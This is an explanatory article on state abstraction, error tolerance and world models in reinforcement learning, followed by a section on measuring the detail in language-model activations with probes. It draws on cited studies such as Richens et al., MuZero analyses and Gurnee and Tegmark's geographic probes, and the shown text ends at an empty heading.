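Most tasks involve choosing a good action, and usually far fewer actions are good than are legal. This matters in *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns from rewards how to act over many steps. Researchers in this field call grouping states *state abstraction*. They usually describe a task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which specifies the states, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards.

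*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) gave the field's many proposals for grouping states a common framework. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types of abstraction from this work. The types differ in what two states must share before a system may merge them.

The strictest requirement is to preserve the whole dynamics, so two states can share a group only if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group. The loosest is to preserve only the best action, so two states can share a group if the same action is best in both. Other requirements fall in between, such as grouping two states only if each action has the same long-run value in both.

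Suppose the piece on the five-position line has to reach position 5, and each move loses one point. The best action is "right" at positions 1 to 4, and no move is needed at position 5. The two groups {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5} are therefore enough to preserve the best action. Preserving the whole dynamics requires keeping all five positions separate. Position 4 differs from 3 because one move right from 4 reaches the goal. Position 3 then differs from 2 because one move right from 3 reaches 4, and the same reasoning separates 2 from 1.

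A representation can preserve the dynamics and still leave things out. Suppose we add a lamp that switches between red and green at random and affects neither the piece nor the rewards. There are now ten states, one for each combination of position and colour, but a system can merge the two colours at every position and still meet the strict requirement. "The whole dynamics" here means everything that could affect the rewards, now or later.

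If the goal moves to position 3, the best action becomes "right" at 1 and 2, and "left" at 4 and 5. A system with only two groups has merged positions 1 to 4, so it can't determine which way to go within that group, whereas a system that distinguishes all five positions can work out a new route. Even with the goal at 5, the two groups don't specify how many moves remain, so the system couldn't predict when the piece will arrive. Forming the two groups also requires already knowing the best actions. The grouping stores the result of planning, and in general it needn't contain enough information for a system to do the planning itself.

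The task description "the model only has to reach the goal" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether the goal ever moves, or whether the model must work out the route or only follow it. An evaluator who leaves these questions open could accept either two groups or five, and could choose whichever makes the model look better.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact abstraction, which groups only identical situations, saves nothing in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. Two street corners, for example, will rarely be exactly the same distance from a destination. Abel and colleagues therefore study grouping states that are merely similar, which introduces some error.

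### How people simplify a maze

When planning, people seem to leave out much of what they don't need. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with mazes on a computer screen. The simplified mazes that Yildirim and Paul describe come from this paper, which also gives a precise account of how much a planner should leave out.

In their model, a planner chooses which of a maze's obstacles to include in a mental map. For each possible selection c, the model finds the best plan for a maze that contains only those obstacles, then calculates how well the plan would do in the real maze. The value of the representation is

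VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the plan made with selection c, U(π_c) is its utility in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. Each step towards the goal and each obstacle in the map subtracts one point, so an obstacle is worth including only if that saves more than one step.

Each maze had seven obstacles, so there were 128 possible selections of obstacles to keep in mind, and the researchers calculated the value of each selection. A planner who keeps only three obstacles does not distinguish between the 16 mazes that differ only in which of the other four are present. The model assigns higher probability to higher-value selections and uses these probabilities to predict how likely a person is to have each obstacle in mind.

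In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings were about 0.13 higher for obstacles whose predicted probability was one standard deviation higher. The result was similar in a second experiment, in which the obstacles became invisible after the first step, so people had to plan their route in advance.

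A simpler explanation for these ratings could be that people just notice whatever is close to their path. So Ho and colleagues designed four more mazes with obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but were far from the best route. Afterwards, they showed participants two obstacles, only one of which had been in the maze, and asked which it was. The model predicted how often people answered correctly and how confident they were.

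Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned anything. One group saw the same patterns for as long as the planners had studied them, but was waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of markers along a route that one of the planners had taken. Looking at a maze and moving through it might both affect memory, so the researchers adjusted for the control groups' answers. The model still helped predict what the planners remembered.

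Memory is indirect evidence of what someone had in mind while planning. In another version of the experiment, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. Participants were more likely to uncover the obstacles the model predicted they would need, and spent longer on them. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the start and how often a standard search algorithm would run into it. On each of their nine measures, leaving out the model's prediction caused the largest or second-largest drop in fit of any predictor.

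The experiments give good evidence that people keep the obstacles that matter for their plan, but much less evidence about how people identify those obstacles. Planning with 128 different maps to find the best simplification takes far more work than planning once with the full maze. Ho and colleagues state that their calculation isn't meant to describe what happens in people's heads, and they leave the method people actually use to future research.

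da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, found part of the answer by reanalysing these data and running a new experiment with eye tracking. People who were aware of an obstacle also tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours, including neighbours that were irrelevant to the route. The original model doesn't predict this. People also came closer to the model's predictions when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right of the maze. It looks as though attention selects a region of the maze, and some useless obstacles come with it.

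Strictly speaking, people's maps are more detailed than the task requires. But the extra obstacles exist, so including them doesn't make the map false. As da Silva Castanheira and colleagues note, someone could represent every obstacle in the maze and still reach the goal. The only drawback is the extra effort. A researcher who saw only the finished route couldn't tell how many obstacles that person had in mind.

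## How much error can a task tolerate?

A map can show every street a courier needs and still get some of the distances wrong. Whether that matters depends on how close the courier's options are in travel time. Say two routes lead to Mill Lane, one taking 20 minutes and the other 26. The courier will take the faster route as long as the map's estimates rank it first, even if both estimates are wrong.

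The *tolerance* of a task is the largest error that leaves performance acceptable. Suppose the task is to choose between options A and B, whose true values are a and b, and A is better by a margin m = a − b. The choice will be correct if each estimate is off by less than m/2, because the estimate for A is then above a − m/2, the estimate for B is below b + m/2, and these two limits are equal.

The routes differ by six minutes, so the courier will choose correctly as long as each estimate is off by less than three. If the map overestimates the faster route by 2.9 minutes and underestimates the slower one by the same amount, the estimates are 22.9 and 23.1 minutes, and the courier still takes the faster route. If both errors are 3.5 minutes, the estimates are 23.5 and 22.5, and the courier takes the slower route.

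A representation can contain large errors and still lead to the right choice. A map that overestimates the travel time of two routes by ten minutes each still ranks them correctly, because only the difference between the two errors affects the order. An evaluator who looks only at the average size of the errors could therefore reject a map that never leads anybody to the wrong choice.

The closer the options are, the smaller the tolerance, but a wrong choice also loses less. If the routes take 20 and 20.5 minutes, the rule requires estimates within 15 seconds, yet picking the wrong route wastes only half a minute. In general, if every estimate is within ε of the truth, the option that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the best one. A courier who doesn't mind losing a minute can accept errors of up to 30 seconds, however many routes there are. But the calculation has to use whatever the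 courier cares about. If the parcel must catch a van that leaves in 20 minutes and 15 seconds, losing half a minute could delay the parcel by a day.

To apply the rule to a representation, we have to convert it into the units of the feature represented. At 30 kilometres an hour, three minutes is 1.5 kilometres. The map that places Mill Lane two blocks too far north, say 200 metres, changes the estimates by about 24 seconds. That is far too little to affect the choice between the 20-minute and 26-minute routes, but the courier who follows the map will still end up on the wrong street. (How much safety margin to leave below such a limit is a separate decision.)

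### Why long tasks need finer models

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one error is at most 20 percent, the sum of the chances for the individual steps. It reaches 20 percent if no run ever contains two errors. If the errors are independent, it is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

If a model has a 1 percent error rate at each step and its errors all fall in the same few runs, the chance of any error in a run could be as low as 1 percent. An evaluator who doesn't know how the errors cluster can still use the sum of the per-step error rates as an upper limit on that chance. For a 20-step task, an error rate just under 0.05 percent per step is always enough to keep the chance of any error below 1 percent.

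Errors in quantities accumulate too. If each of the courier's routes runs along 20 streets, the estimate for a route is the sum of 20 estimates. To guarantee that the total is off by less than three minutes, each street's estimate must be off by less than nine seconds. If each route has 40 streets and the three-minute limit stays the same, the limit per street falls to 4.5 seconds. These limits assume the worst case, in which all the estimates are too high or all are too low. Independent errors of about nine seconds, each equally likely to be too high or too low, would partly cancel and typically add up to about 40 seconds over 20 streets.

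A task can also tolerate more error when something corrects the errors along the way. A courier who reads the street sign at each corner can notice a wrong turn before making another turn. A simulator that predicts each state from its own previous prediction has no such check, so small errors can build up into a large departure from reality. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) calls this "fidelity drift".

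### What an agent's choices reveal about its world model

Keeping error within the limits from these calculations is enough for good choices, but an agent might choose well with a worse model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask how accurate the information in an agent must be, given how well the agent pursues its goals. They prove their answer under three sets of assumptions.

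- **The environment** has finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent can see which state it is in.
- **The goals** are sequences of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. Its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
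- **The agent** always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The number δ measures its *regret*, or how far it falls short. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.1, this agent succeeds at least 45 percent of the time.

A world model here means an estimate of every transition probability P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues recover these probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. Suppose a lift button opens the doors 30 percent of the time, and a researcher wants to find out whether the agent's choices reflect this:

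1. The researcher gives the agent a goal that involves pressing the button 100 times. The agent can meet it in two ways: by starting with action A and then getting at most k openings, or by starting with action B and then getting more than k.
2. The agent's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.
3. The researcher repeats this with larger and larger values of k. When k is small, "more than k" is the better choice, and when k is large, "at most k" is.
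4. The researcher notes the first k at which the agent picks "at most k", and divides it by 100 to estimate the probability.

A perfect agent switches at 30, the median number of openings. An imperfect agent may switch early or late, but only while the two alternatives have similar chances of success. With δ = 0.5, which allows the agent to succeed only half as often as a perfect one, the switch falls between 28 and 32 under the binomial distribution. So the choices of a rather poor agent still reveal the probability to within two percentage points.

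For the general case, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the lift example, 100 presses make a goal of depth 201, because each press adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the formula limits the error to 0.065, which is looser than the two points we found by direct calculation. A single press gives a depth of 3 and a limit of 0.65, which is almost useless. Quadrupling n − 1 halves the limit, so even an agent that often fails must encode accurate probabilities if it meets the standard on long enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

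The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and the other numbers stay the same, the limit is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard and still be badly wrong about how often a rare accident happens. Richens and colleagues conclude that limited agents need only sparse models of the more common transitions.

They also prove that when an agent's goals must all be met immediately after its first action, even a perfect record on those goals puts no limit on the error in any single transition probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If one button opens the doors more often than another, the agent should press that one, whether the chances are 90 and 80 percent or 2 and 1 percent. An evaluator who tests only immediate choices therefore can't infer from success that the agent knows the probabilities.

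### An experiment, and what it leaves open

Richens and colleagues tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of training, and recovered the probabilities using a simplified version of the procedure. At goal depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The most trained agents' average error also fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, but did not improve further at depth 600.

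All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure worked anyway because their average regret was low. This is encouraging, since real systems are seldom competent at every goal in a large set. But according to an appendix, these agents had an explicit world model, learned from their exploration, and used it to plan. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that it can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent built without a model would develop one.

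We can infer little about an agent's activations from the theorem. The activations produce the agent's choices, so the information those choices reveal must pass through the network somehow. But Richens and colleagues recover that information from many choices made under many goals. For any one goal, the activations may contain only enough to make that choice, such as whether 40 openings in 100 is a lot. The theorem doesn't imply that a probe could read the full table of probabilities from a single pattern of activations, or that the agent uses such a table to plan. The test of competence can also miss knowledge, because an agent with a good model may plan badly and fail it.

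The accuracy that the proof guarantees also depends on the choice of goals. The goals can refer to any individual state, so the agent has to track how likely each state is. If no goal depended on the colour of a lamp that affects nothing else, the agent's success would not show what it knows about the lamp. The proof covers only environments that the agent can see in full, which excludes most situations in which people use language models.

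### Models that are right only about value

If an agent has one fixed goal, its model can be wrong about almost everything. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there. Many planning methods calculate values with a *Bellman update*, which adds the expected reward for the next step to the expected value of the next state:

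(T_π v)(s) = E[ r + γ·v(s′) ]

Here π is the policy, v assigns a value to each state, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

Suppose a road leads to the harbour or to the market with equal probability. The harbour is worth 10 points and the market 2, so the road is worth 6 on average. A false model in which the road always leads to a park worth 6 points gives the road the same value, so a planner using it will make the same choices. The model is wrong about where the road goes, but the error is harmless for this task.

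If the rewards change so that the park is worth nothing, the false model values the road at 0, but the road's true value is still 6. Adding value functions or policies to the lists can only rule models out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the lists grow, until only the true model remains. Similarly, Richens and colleagues get accurate transition probabilities because their agents must do well on a large and varied set of goals.

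The best-known attempt to learn such a model is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Its model was trained to predict rewards, the values of states, and which actions the program's search would favour, but not the next position or screen.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 more on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards that the learned models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The models' predictions were less accurate for policies further from the one that had collected the training data. This limited how much planning with the model could improve on what the agents already did.

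MuZero still performed much better with planning than without it. He and colleagues found that one reason was its *policy prior*, a learned preference for certain actions, which steered the search towards actions whose outcomes the model predicted more accurately. These are old results about one algorithm on simple games, but they illustrate a general risk that a model can be accurate enough for familiar plans and too inaccurate to evaluate a new one. An evaluator should therefore specify which plans the tolerance covers.

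### Does a more faithful simulation help more?

Video generators can be used to test whether realistic predictions are also useful. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) connected them to agents in simulated environments. At each step, the agent proposes several plans, the generator produces images of what each would lead to, and the agent carries out the most promising plan before looking again. In one task, the agent has to identify an object that may be partly hidden, and it can move around for a better view.

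An agent based on a vision-language model succeeded in 50.3 percent of 551 trials without a generator. Adding Wan2.1, a generator controlled by text prompts, raised this to 58.3 percent. The researchers then trained Wan2.1 further on recorded actions and the views that followed them, and the success rate reached 62.6 percent. Across the generators, success tended to rise with what Zhang and colleagues call controllability, or how closely the generated views matched the views the actions really produced. Better-looking images didn't reliably bring more success.

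Accuracy may still matter. Controllability is a better measure of it than visual quality, because controllability involved a comparison with the real scene. The visual quality score came only from programs trained to predict which images people like. Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that had none of the further training, got the best result on this task, 64.8 percent, so that training isn't the only way to make a generator useful.

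The generators helped much less when the same kind of agent had to control a robot arm. The best of them raised its success rate from 44.5 to 46.5 percent, or four more successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is harder to model than a change of view. Controlling an arm probably also tolerates less error, since an agent can recognise a chair from a slightly wrong angle but may drop a cup if its grip is a centimetre off. However, a generator raised the success rate of a different, weaker agent controlling the arm from 24.0 to 44.7 percent, so how much a model helps also depends on how well the agent does without it.

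Later work also distinguishes how realistic a model's output looks from how useful it is. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but showed limited improvement on robot-specific measures. Chen and Zhu distinguish blurred textures, which they consider only aesthetic failures, from events that break physical laws, such as a glass that shatters before it hits the floor. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether a model ranks options correctly over checking its pixel-by-pixel accuracy.

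A correct ranking isn't enough for every task. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a simulator for testing robot control policies. Across 12 policy-task pairs, the success rates it predicted had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other simulators. The best-fit line is y = 0.82x + 10.5, where x is the real success rate and y the simulated one, both in percent. On this line, a policy with a real success rate of 20 percent would score about 27 percent, and one with a real rate of 80 percent would score about 76. The simulator is good for choosing the better of two policies if their results are far enough apart. But it would be a poor way to check whether a policy succeeds at least 25 percent of the time, because the policy with a real rate of 20 percent would pass.

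### Language models as simulators

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate text-only environments by predicting how the environment will respond to an agent's next action, given the history so far. They measured one-step accuracy, which is the share of responses the model predicts exactly from a real history, and consistency. To calculate consistency, they let an agent attempt tasks in the simulator, replayed its actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's usual success rate in the real environment. The results below are for a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with consistency calculated from the average results of seven agents.

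| Environment | One-step accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The simulator predicted WebShop's responses more accurately than TextWorld's, but plans made in the simulated WebShop transferred much less well. Most of the mismatches in TextWorld must have been harmless, because if each one had ruined the attempt, and mismatches were independent, only about 18 percent of five-step plans would have survived. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways, so an exact comparison counts correct paraphrases as errors. In WebShop, the simulator had to invent search results, and an agent can't buy a product that the real shop doesn't list. When the researchers started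 the simulation from real search results, consistency for the GPT-4o agent rose from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

A simulator can have high consistency and still overestimate how often an agent succeeds. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 50 percent of its attempts inside the simulator, but in only 36.6 percent when the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. Its usual success rate there was 36.8 percent, so its consistency was 0.99 even though the simulator's figure was 13 points too high.

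As with MuZero, unfamiliar behaviour made the predictions less reliable. The training data came from GPT-4o, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini often acted in ways the data didn't cover. In a smaller experiment on SciWorld, GPT-4o-mini's consistency was 0.49 with a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's attempts. It rose to 0.81 with a simulator trained on the same amount of data from four different agents, none of which was GPT-4o-mini.

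Even the WebShop simulator was accurate enough for a narrower task. A purchase in WebShop ends the attempt and can't be undone, so the researchers had agents simulate it first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten checks per attempt, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 34.9 percent, and GPT-5's from 51.0 to 53.3 percent. With up to 50, GPT-5's gain shrank to half a point, perhaps because repeated checking led it into situations the simulator handled badly. For this task, the simulator only has to predict whether a purchase will succeed, not invent a realistic shop, and it can be wrong fairly often as long as it prevents more bad purchases than good ones.

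## How can the detail in a model's activations be measured?

An evaluator can test how much geographic detail a model has by training three separate probes on its activations for city names, to predict the continent, the country, and the latitude and longitude, and seeing which succeed. The results are usually hard to interpret because researchers train probes on true labels, and a probe can learn some geography from those labels that isn't in the activations.

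### A probing study, step by step

The evaluator first chooses a feature and a resolution, and a probe can't reveal more detail than its labels have. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) used linear probes for relations between UK wards, which are small electoral districts. One relation was whether two wards are "close" or "far", divided at the average distance between wards, 47.76 km. Even a perfect score would show little detail, because a representation could confuse 1 km with 47 km as long as it separated 47 from 48.

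The next step is to collect activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States, and 19,838 in New York City through Llama-2, a family of open-weight models. They saved the activations at each name's last token in every layer.

To train a linear probe, they put the activations in a matrix A, with one row per place, and the true coordinates in a matrix Y. The probe is a matrix of weights W that minimises

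‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) uses an even simpler probe for countries. It averages a model's activations over all the questions that the model answered with the same country, such as "Argentina", and then finds the average closest to the activations for a new question. Averages from questions about people also identify the country in questions about towns and films. But the probe identifies the country the model answers with, even when that answer is wrong, so the evaluator has to check accuracy separately.

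The evaluator then tests the probe on places that were not in its training data. This is essential because an activation in the largest Llama-2 model has 8,192 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can usually fit 8,000 training places exactly, even if their coordinates are random.

The choice of test cases can also change the result. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, including one version of the open-weight model GPT-OSS that received coordinates as text and another that received them as a continuous vector. For Los Angeles locations in the training data, the two versions' descriptions were about equally similar to the real ones, scoring 0.558 with text and 0.556 with the vector. In parts of the city left out of the training data, the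 text version scored 0.533 and the vector version 0.552. Copying the descriptions of the nearest training locations scored 0.521 there, so the text version was only slightly better than copying.

Finally, the evaluator compares the probe with a baseline. For coordinates, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that is no better than guessing the average scores 0. A probe can also score below 0.

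A probe's score depends on the layer it reads. In Llama-2, the score rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that reads walks on 4-by-4 grids. At layer 8, a linear probe recovered a position's coordinates with an R² of 0.93, but by layer 12 the activations grouped positions by the moves available from them, which puts the 16 positions of a complete grid into nine groups. An evaluator who probed only layer 12 could conclude that the model never represented the full position.

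### What a good fit means in kilometres

Gurnee and Tegmark's results for Llama-2-70b, the largest model they tested, show how the fit changes with the size of the area.

| Places | R² | Error relative to guessing the average | Proximity error | Proximity error, region held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 30% | 0.071 | 0.164 (countries) |
| United States | 0.864 | 37% | 0.121 | 0.188 (states) |
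| New York City | 0.359 | 80% | 0.262 | 0.433 (boroughs) |

The third column is calculated from the second. R² compares squared errors, so the typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error of always guessing the average. For the world, this factor is √0.089, or about 0.30.

To convert R² into an error in kilometres, we need to know how spread out the places are. If the latitudes in the world dataset have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, about 2,200 km, and the same R² applies to latitude alone, the typical error is about 660 km. If the standard deviation in New York is 8 km, the typical error there is about 6.4 km. The New York probe therefore makes errors about a hundred times smaller, despite its much worse fit. But the activations don't necessarily contain more detail about New York. The probe learned from its training data that every place is in the city, and even guessing the average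 latitude every time would give a typical error of only 8 km.

Gurnee and Tegmark note that a 500 km error matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, where places are further apart, so they also report *proximity error*. For each place, this is the percentage of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. Random predictions give 50 percent. The typical figure for the world dataset is 7 percent, which is enough to mix up many neighbouring towns.

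### Coordinates or just countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious problem with coordinate probes. A linear probe can produce a recognisable map of the world even if the activations record only which country each place is in. The probe can learn the coordinates of each country's centre from its training labels and predict those coordinates for every place in the country.

Such a probe can score very well. If latitudes have a standard deviation of 20 degrees worldwide and 5 degrees within countries, always predicting the country's centre gives an R² of

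1 − (5/20)² ≈ 0.94

This is higher than the 0.911 that Gurnee and Tegmark found, so the score for the whole world can't show that the activations contain any detail finer than the country.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out all the places in one country, training the probe on the rest, and repeating the process for other countries. Proximity error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the left-out country in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong absolute position. They call this result weak evidence that the model itself represents locations, and accept that a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could also explain it.

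The American dataset is better evidence of detail below the level of countries, because predicting location from the country alone would give an R² of 0. The probe's R² of 0.864 must come from something finer, though it might only be the state or region. In New York, the probe did little better than chance on boroughs missing from its training data. Llama-2-70b seems to have had a fairly good map of American regions and a very rough one of New York. The R² for New York rose from 0.219 in the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.359 in the largest, so these 2023 results are a poor guide to the detail in larger, newer models.

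An evaluator can also directly measure detail below the country level by replacing the worldwide average in the formula for R² with the average for each country. A probe that always predicts the country's centre then scores 0. The evaluator can do the same with states or boroughs to find the smallest area within which the probe still does better than guessing the centre.

Models' answers also become less accurate at finer resolutions. *GPSBench* (2026), which asks models what is at given coordinates, concludes that they have coarse geographic knowledge but lack a detailed mapping from coordinates to cities. For the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, one answer was Akure, a larger city nearby. But this task goes from coordinates to names, while the probes go from names to coordinates, so a model might fail it and still have accurate information about where Emure-Ekiti is.

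### One square or the whole board?

Suppose a probe reads each of the 64 squares on a game board correctly 99 percent of the time. If errors on different squares are independent, the probability that it gets the whole board right is

0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53

The true share of boards that are entirely correct depends on how the errors cluster, as with errors over the steps of a long task, and it could be anything from 36 to 99 percent. The score for individual squares is the same in every case, so an evaluator who needs whole boards to be correct has to measure that share directly.

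Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) reported both kinds of score in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They studied two early language models, BART and T5, on stories in which the situation keeps changing. In the TextWorld games, a player moves around rooms and handles objects. The probe labelled statements such as "the chest is open" as true, false or unknown, so it could distinguish statements the text leaves open from those it contradicts.

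For T5, the main probe got every statement right for 96.9 percent of objects and pairs of objects, but recovered only 53.8 percent of complete states. A version that read only the last mention of each object recovered 58.6 percent of complete states. A baseline that always predicted an object's most common condition got 81.8 percent of objects right, but only 1.8 percent of complete states. The probe's advantage is therefore much clearer when we count complete states.

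A complete state can also include more than a task needs. The T5 probe got all the properties right, such as whether things are open or locked, in 98.5 percent of states. It got all the relations right, such as which room is north of which, in only 54.4 percent. The first figure matters for a task about locked doors, and the second matters when a player has to find the way back to the kitchen.

The other stories, called Alchemy, describe people pouring, mixing and draining the contents of seven beakers. The T5 probe was right about 75.5 percent of beakers and 14.3 percent of complete states, close to the 14.0 percent (0.755⁷) expected if its errors were independent. The BART probe was right about nearly as many beakers, 75.0 percent, but only 7.6 percent of complete states, so accuracy on complete states can't safely be calculated from accuracy on individual beakers.

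An average over beakers also hides where the errors are. The BART probe was wrong on 13.3 percent of the untouched beakers and 44.6 percent of those whose contents had changed. The untouched ones are easy because the opening sentences state what is in them. Scoring only whether each beaker is empty would still count most of the errors, because 63.2 percent of the wrong predictions were that a beaker was empty when it wasn't.

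### When the probe supplies the detail

A probe can add information of its own even when it is tested on new cases. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task that it can do only by memorising. Their original task was to predict each word's part of speech. In the *control task*, each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the original task minus its accuracy on the control task. In one experiment, a linear probe and a small neural network both got about 97 percent on the real labels, but on the random labels the linear probe got about 71 percent and the network about 93 percent. The network's success on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about the activations.

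A similar control could help show whether the activations encode a city's location or only its country. The evaluator moves each country to a random position on the map, keeps its cities together, and trains a new probe on the scrambled coordinates. If the new probe predicts the scrambled positions of new cities as well as the original probe predicts their real positions, the activations may encode only the country, and the probe may have learned where each country is from the training coordinates.

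Making the probe smaller also limits what it supplies. Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to a few *principal components*, the directions in which they vary most, so that the probe had 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. With few components, the probe could put places in roughly the right order along each axis, but it needed more components to predict their coordinates well. They take this as a sign that the model represents the layout, and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert it into latitude and longitude.

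Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much help a probe needs. Imagine sending someone the labels for a list of cities when that person already has the activations. The better the activations predict the labels, the shorter the message can be. In one version of the method, the sender divides the list into blocks and trains a new probe after each block on all the labels sent so far. The length of the message in bits is

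L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here n₁ is the number of cities in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next block's labels.

Suppose there are 800 cities in four regions, divided into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. Encoding the regions of the first block takes 2 bits per city, or 200 bits. If the later blocks take 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 bits per city, they add 80 bits each, for a total of 440. With another model's activations, the later blocks might take 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2 bits per city, for a total of 640. The final probes are equally good, so their final scores would not distinguish the two models. But the regions are easier to read from the first model's activations, because the probe needs fewer examples to learn how.

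None of these measures shows whether the model made the information easier to read, because a probe may recover it just as well from the raw input. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in IRIS, a network that simulates Atari games. In Breakout, a linear probe recovered the paddle's position with an R² of 0.9994 from the network's activations and 0.9989 from raw pixels. For the ball's horizontal position, the R² was 0.85 from activations and −1.31 from raw pixels. Only the result for the ball suggests that the network made the position easier to read.

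Probe accuracy on text also has to be judged against what the text already states. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes recovered spatial relations almost perfectly from a small Llama model that had read sentences such as "The cup is above the table". High accuracy isn't surprising here, because the sentence contains the word "above". The researchers also checked whether opposite relations point in opposite directions, as they should if the activations represent a layout. At layer 24, "left" and "right" were within about 15 degrees of being exact opposites, but "above" and "below" were 63 degrees off, and "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off, which makes them nearly perpendicular. All three pairs came within about 12 degrees after the researchers projected the activations onto a few principal components,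 so the consistent layout occupies only a small part of the activations.

About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so a probe might have picked up the region from the name. Even when a city's name doesn't include its region, the words that often appear near it in text hint at where the city is. *Word embeddings*, which give each word one fixed vector based on those nearby words, contain rough geographic information. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) therefore reruns published analyses with word embeddings in place of the models' activations. It also cites a 2021 finding by Liétard and colleagues that three early language models were no better than word embeddings at predicting the coordinates of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that such earlier work covered only small models and a few hundred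 cities, but they didn't run the comparison on their own data, so it is hard to judge how much of their probes' fit could be explained by word statistics.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest another check, based on Hewitt and Liang's work: probing a network that turns the input into activations at random. If that probe works equally well, the trained network's activations give no evidence that it learned anything about the feature.

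### What does a failed probe prove?

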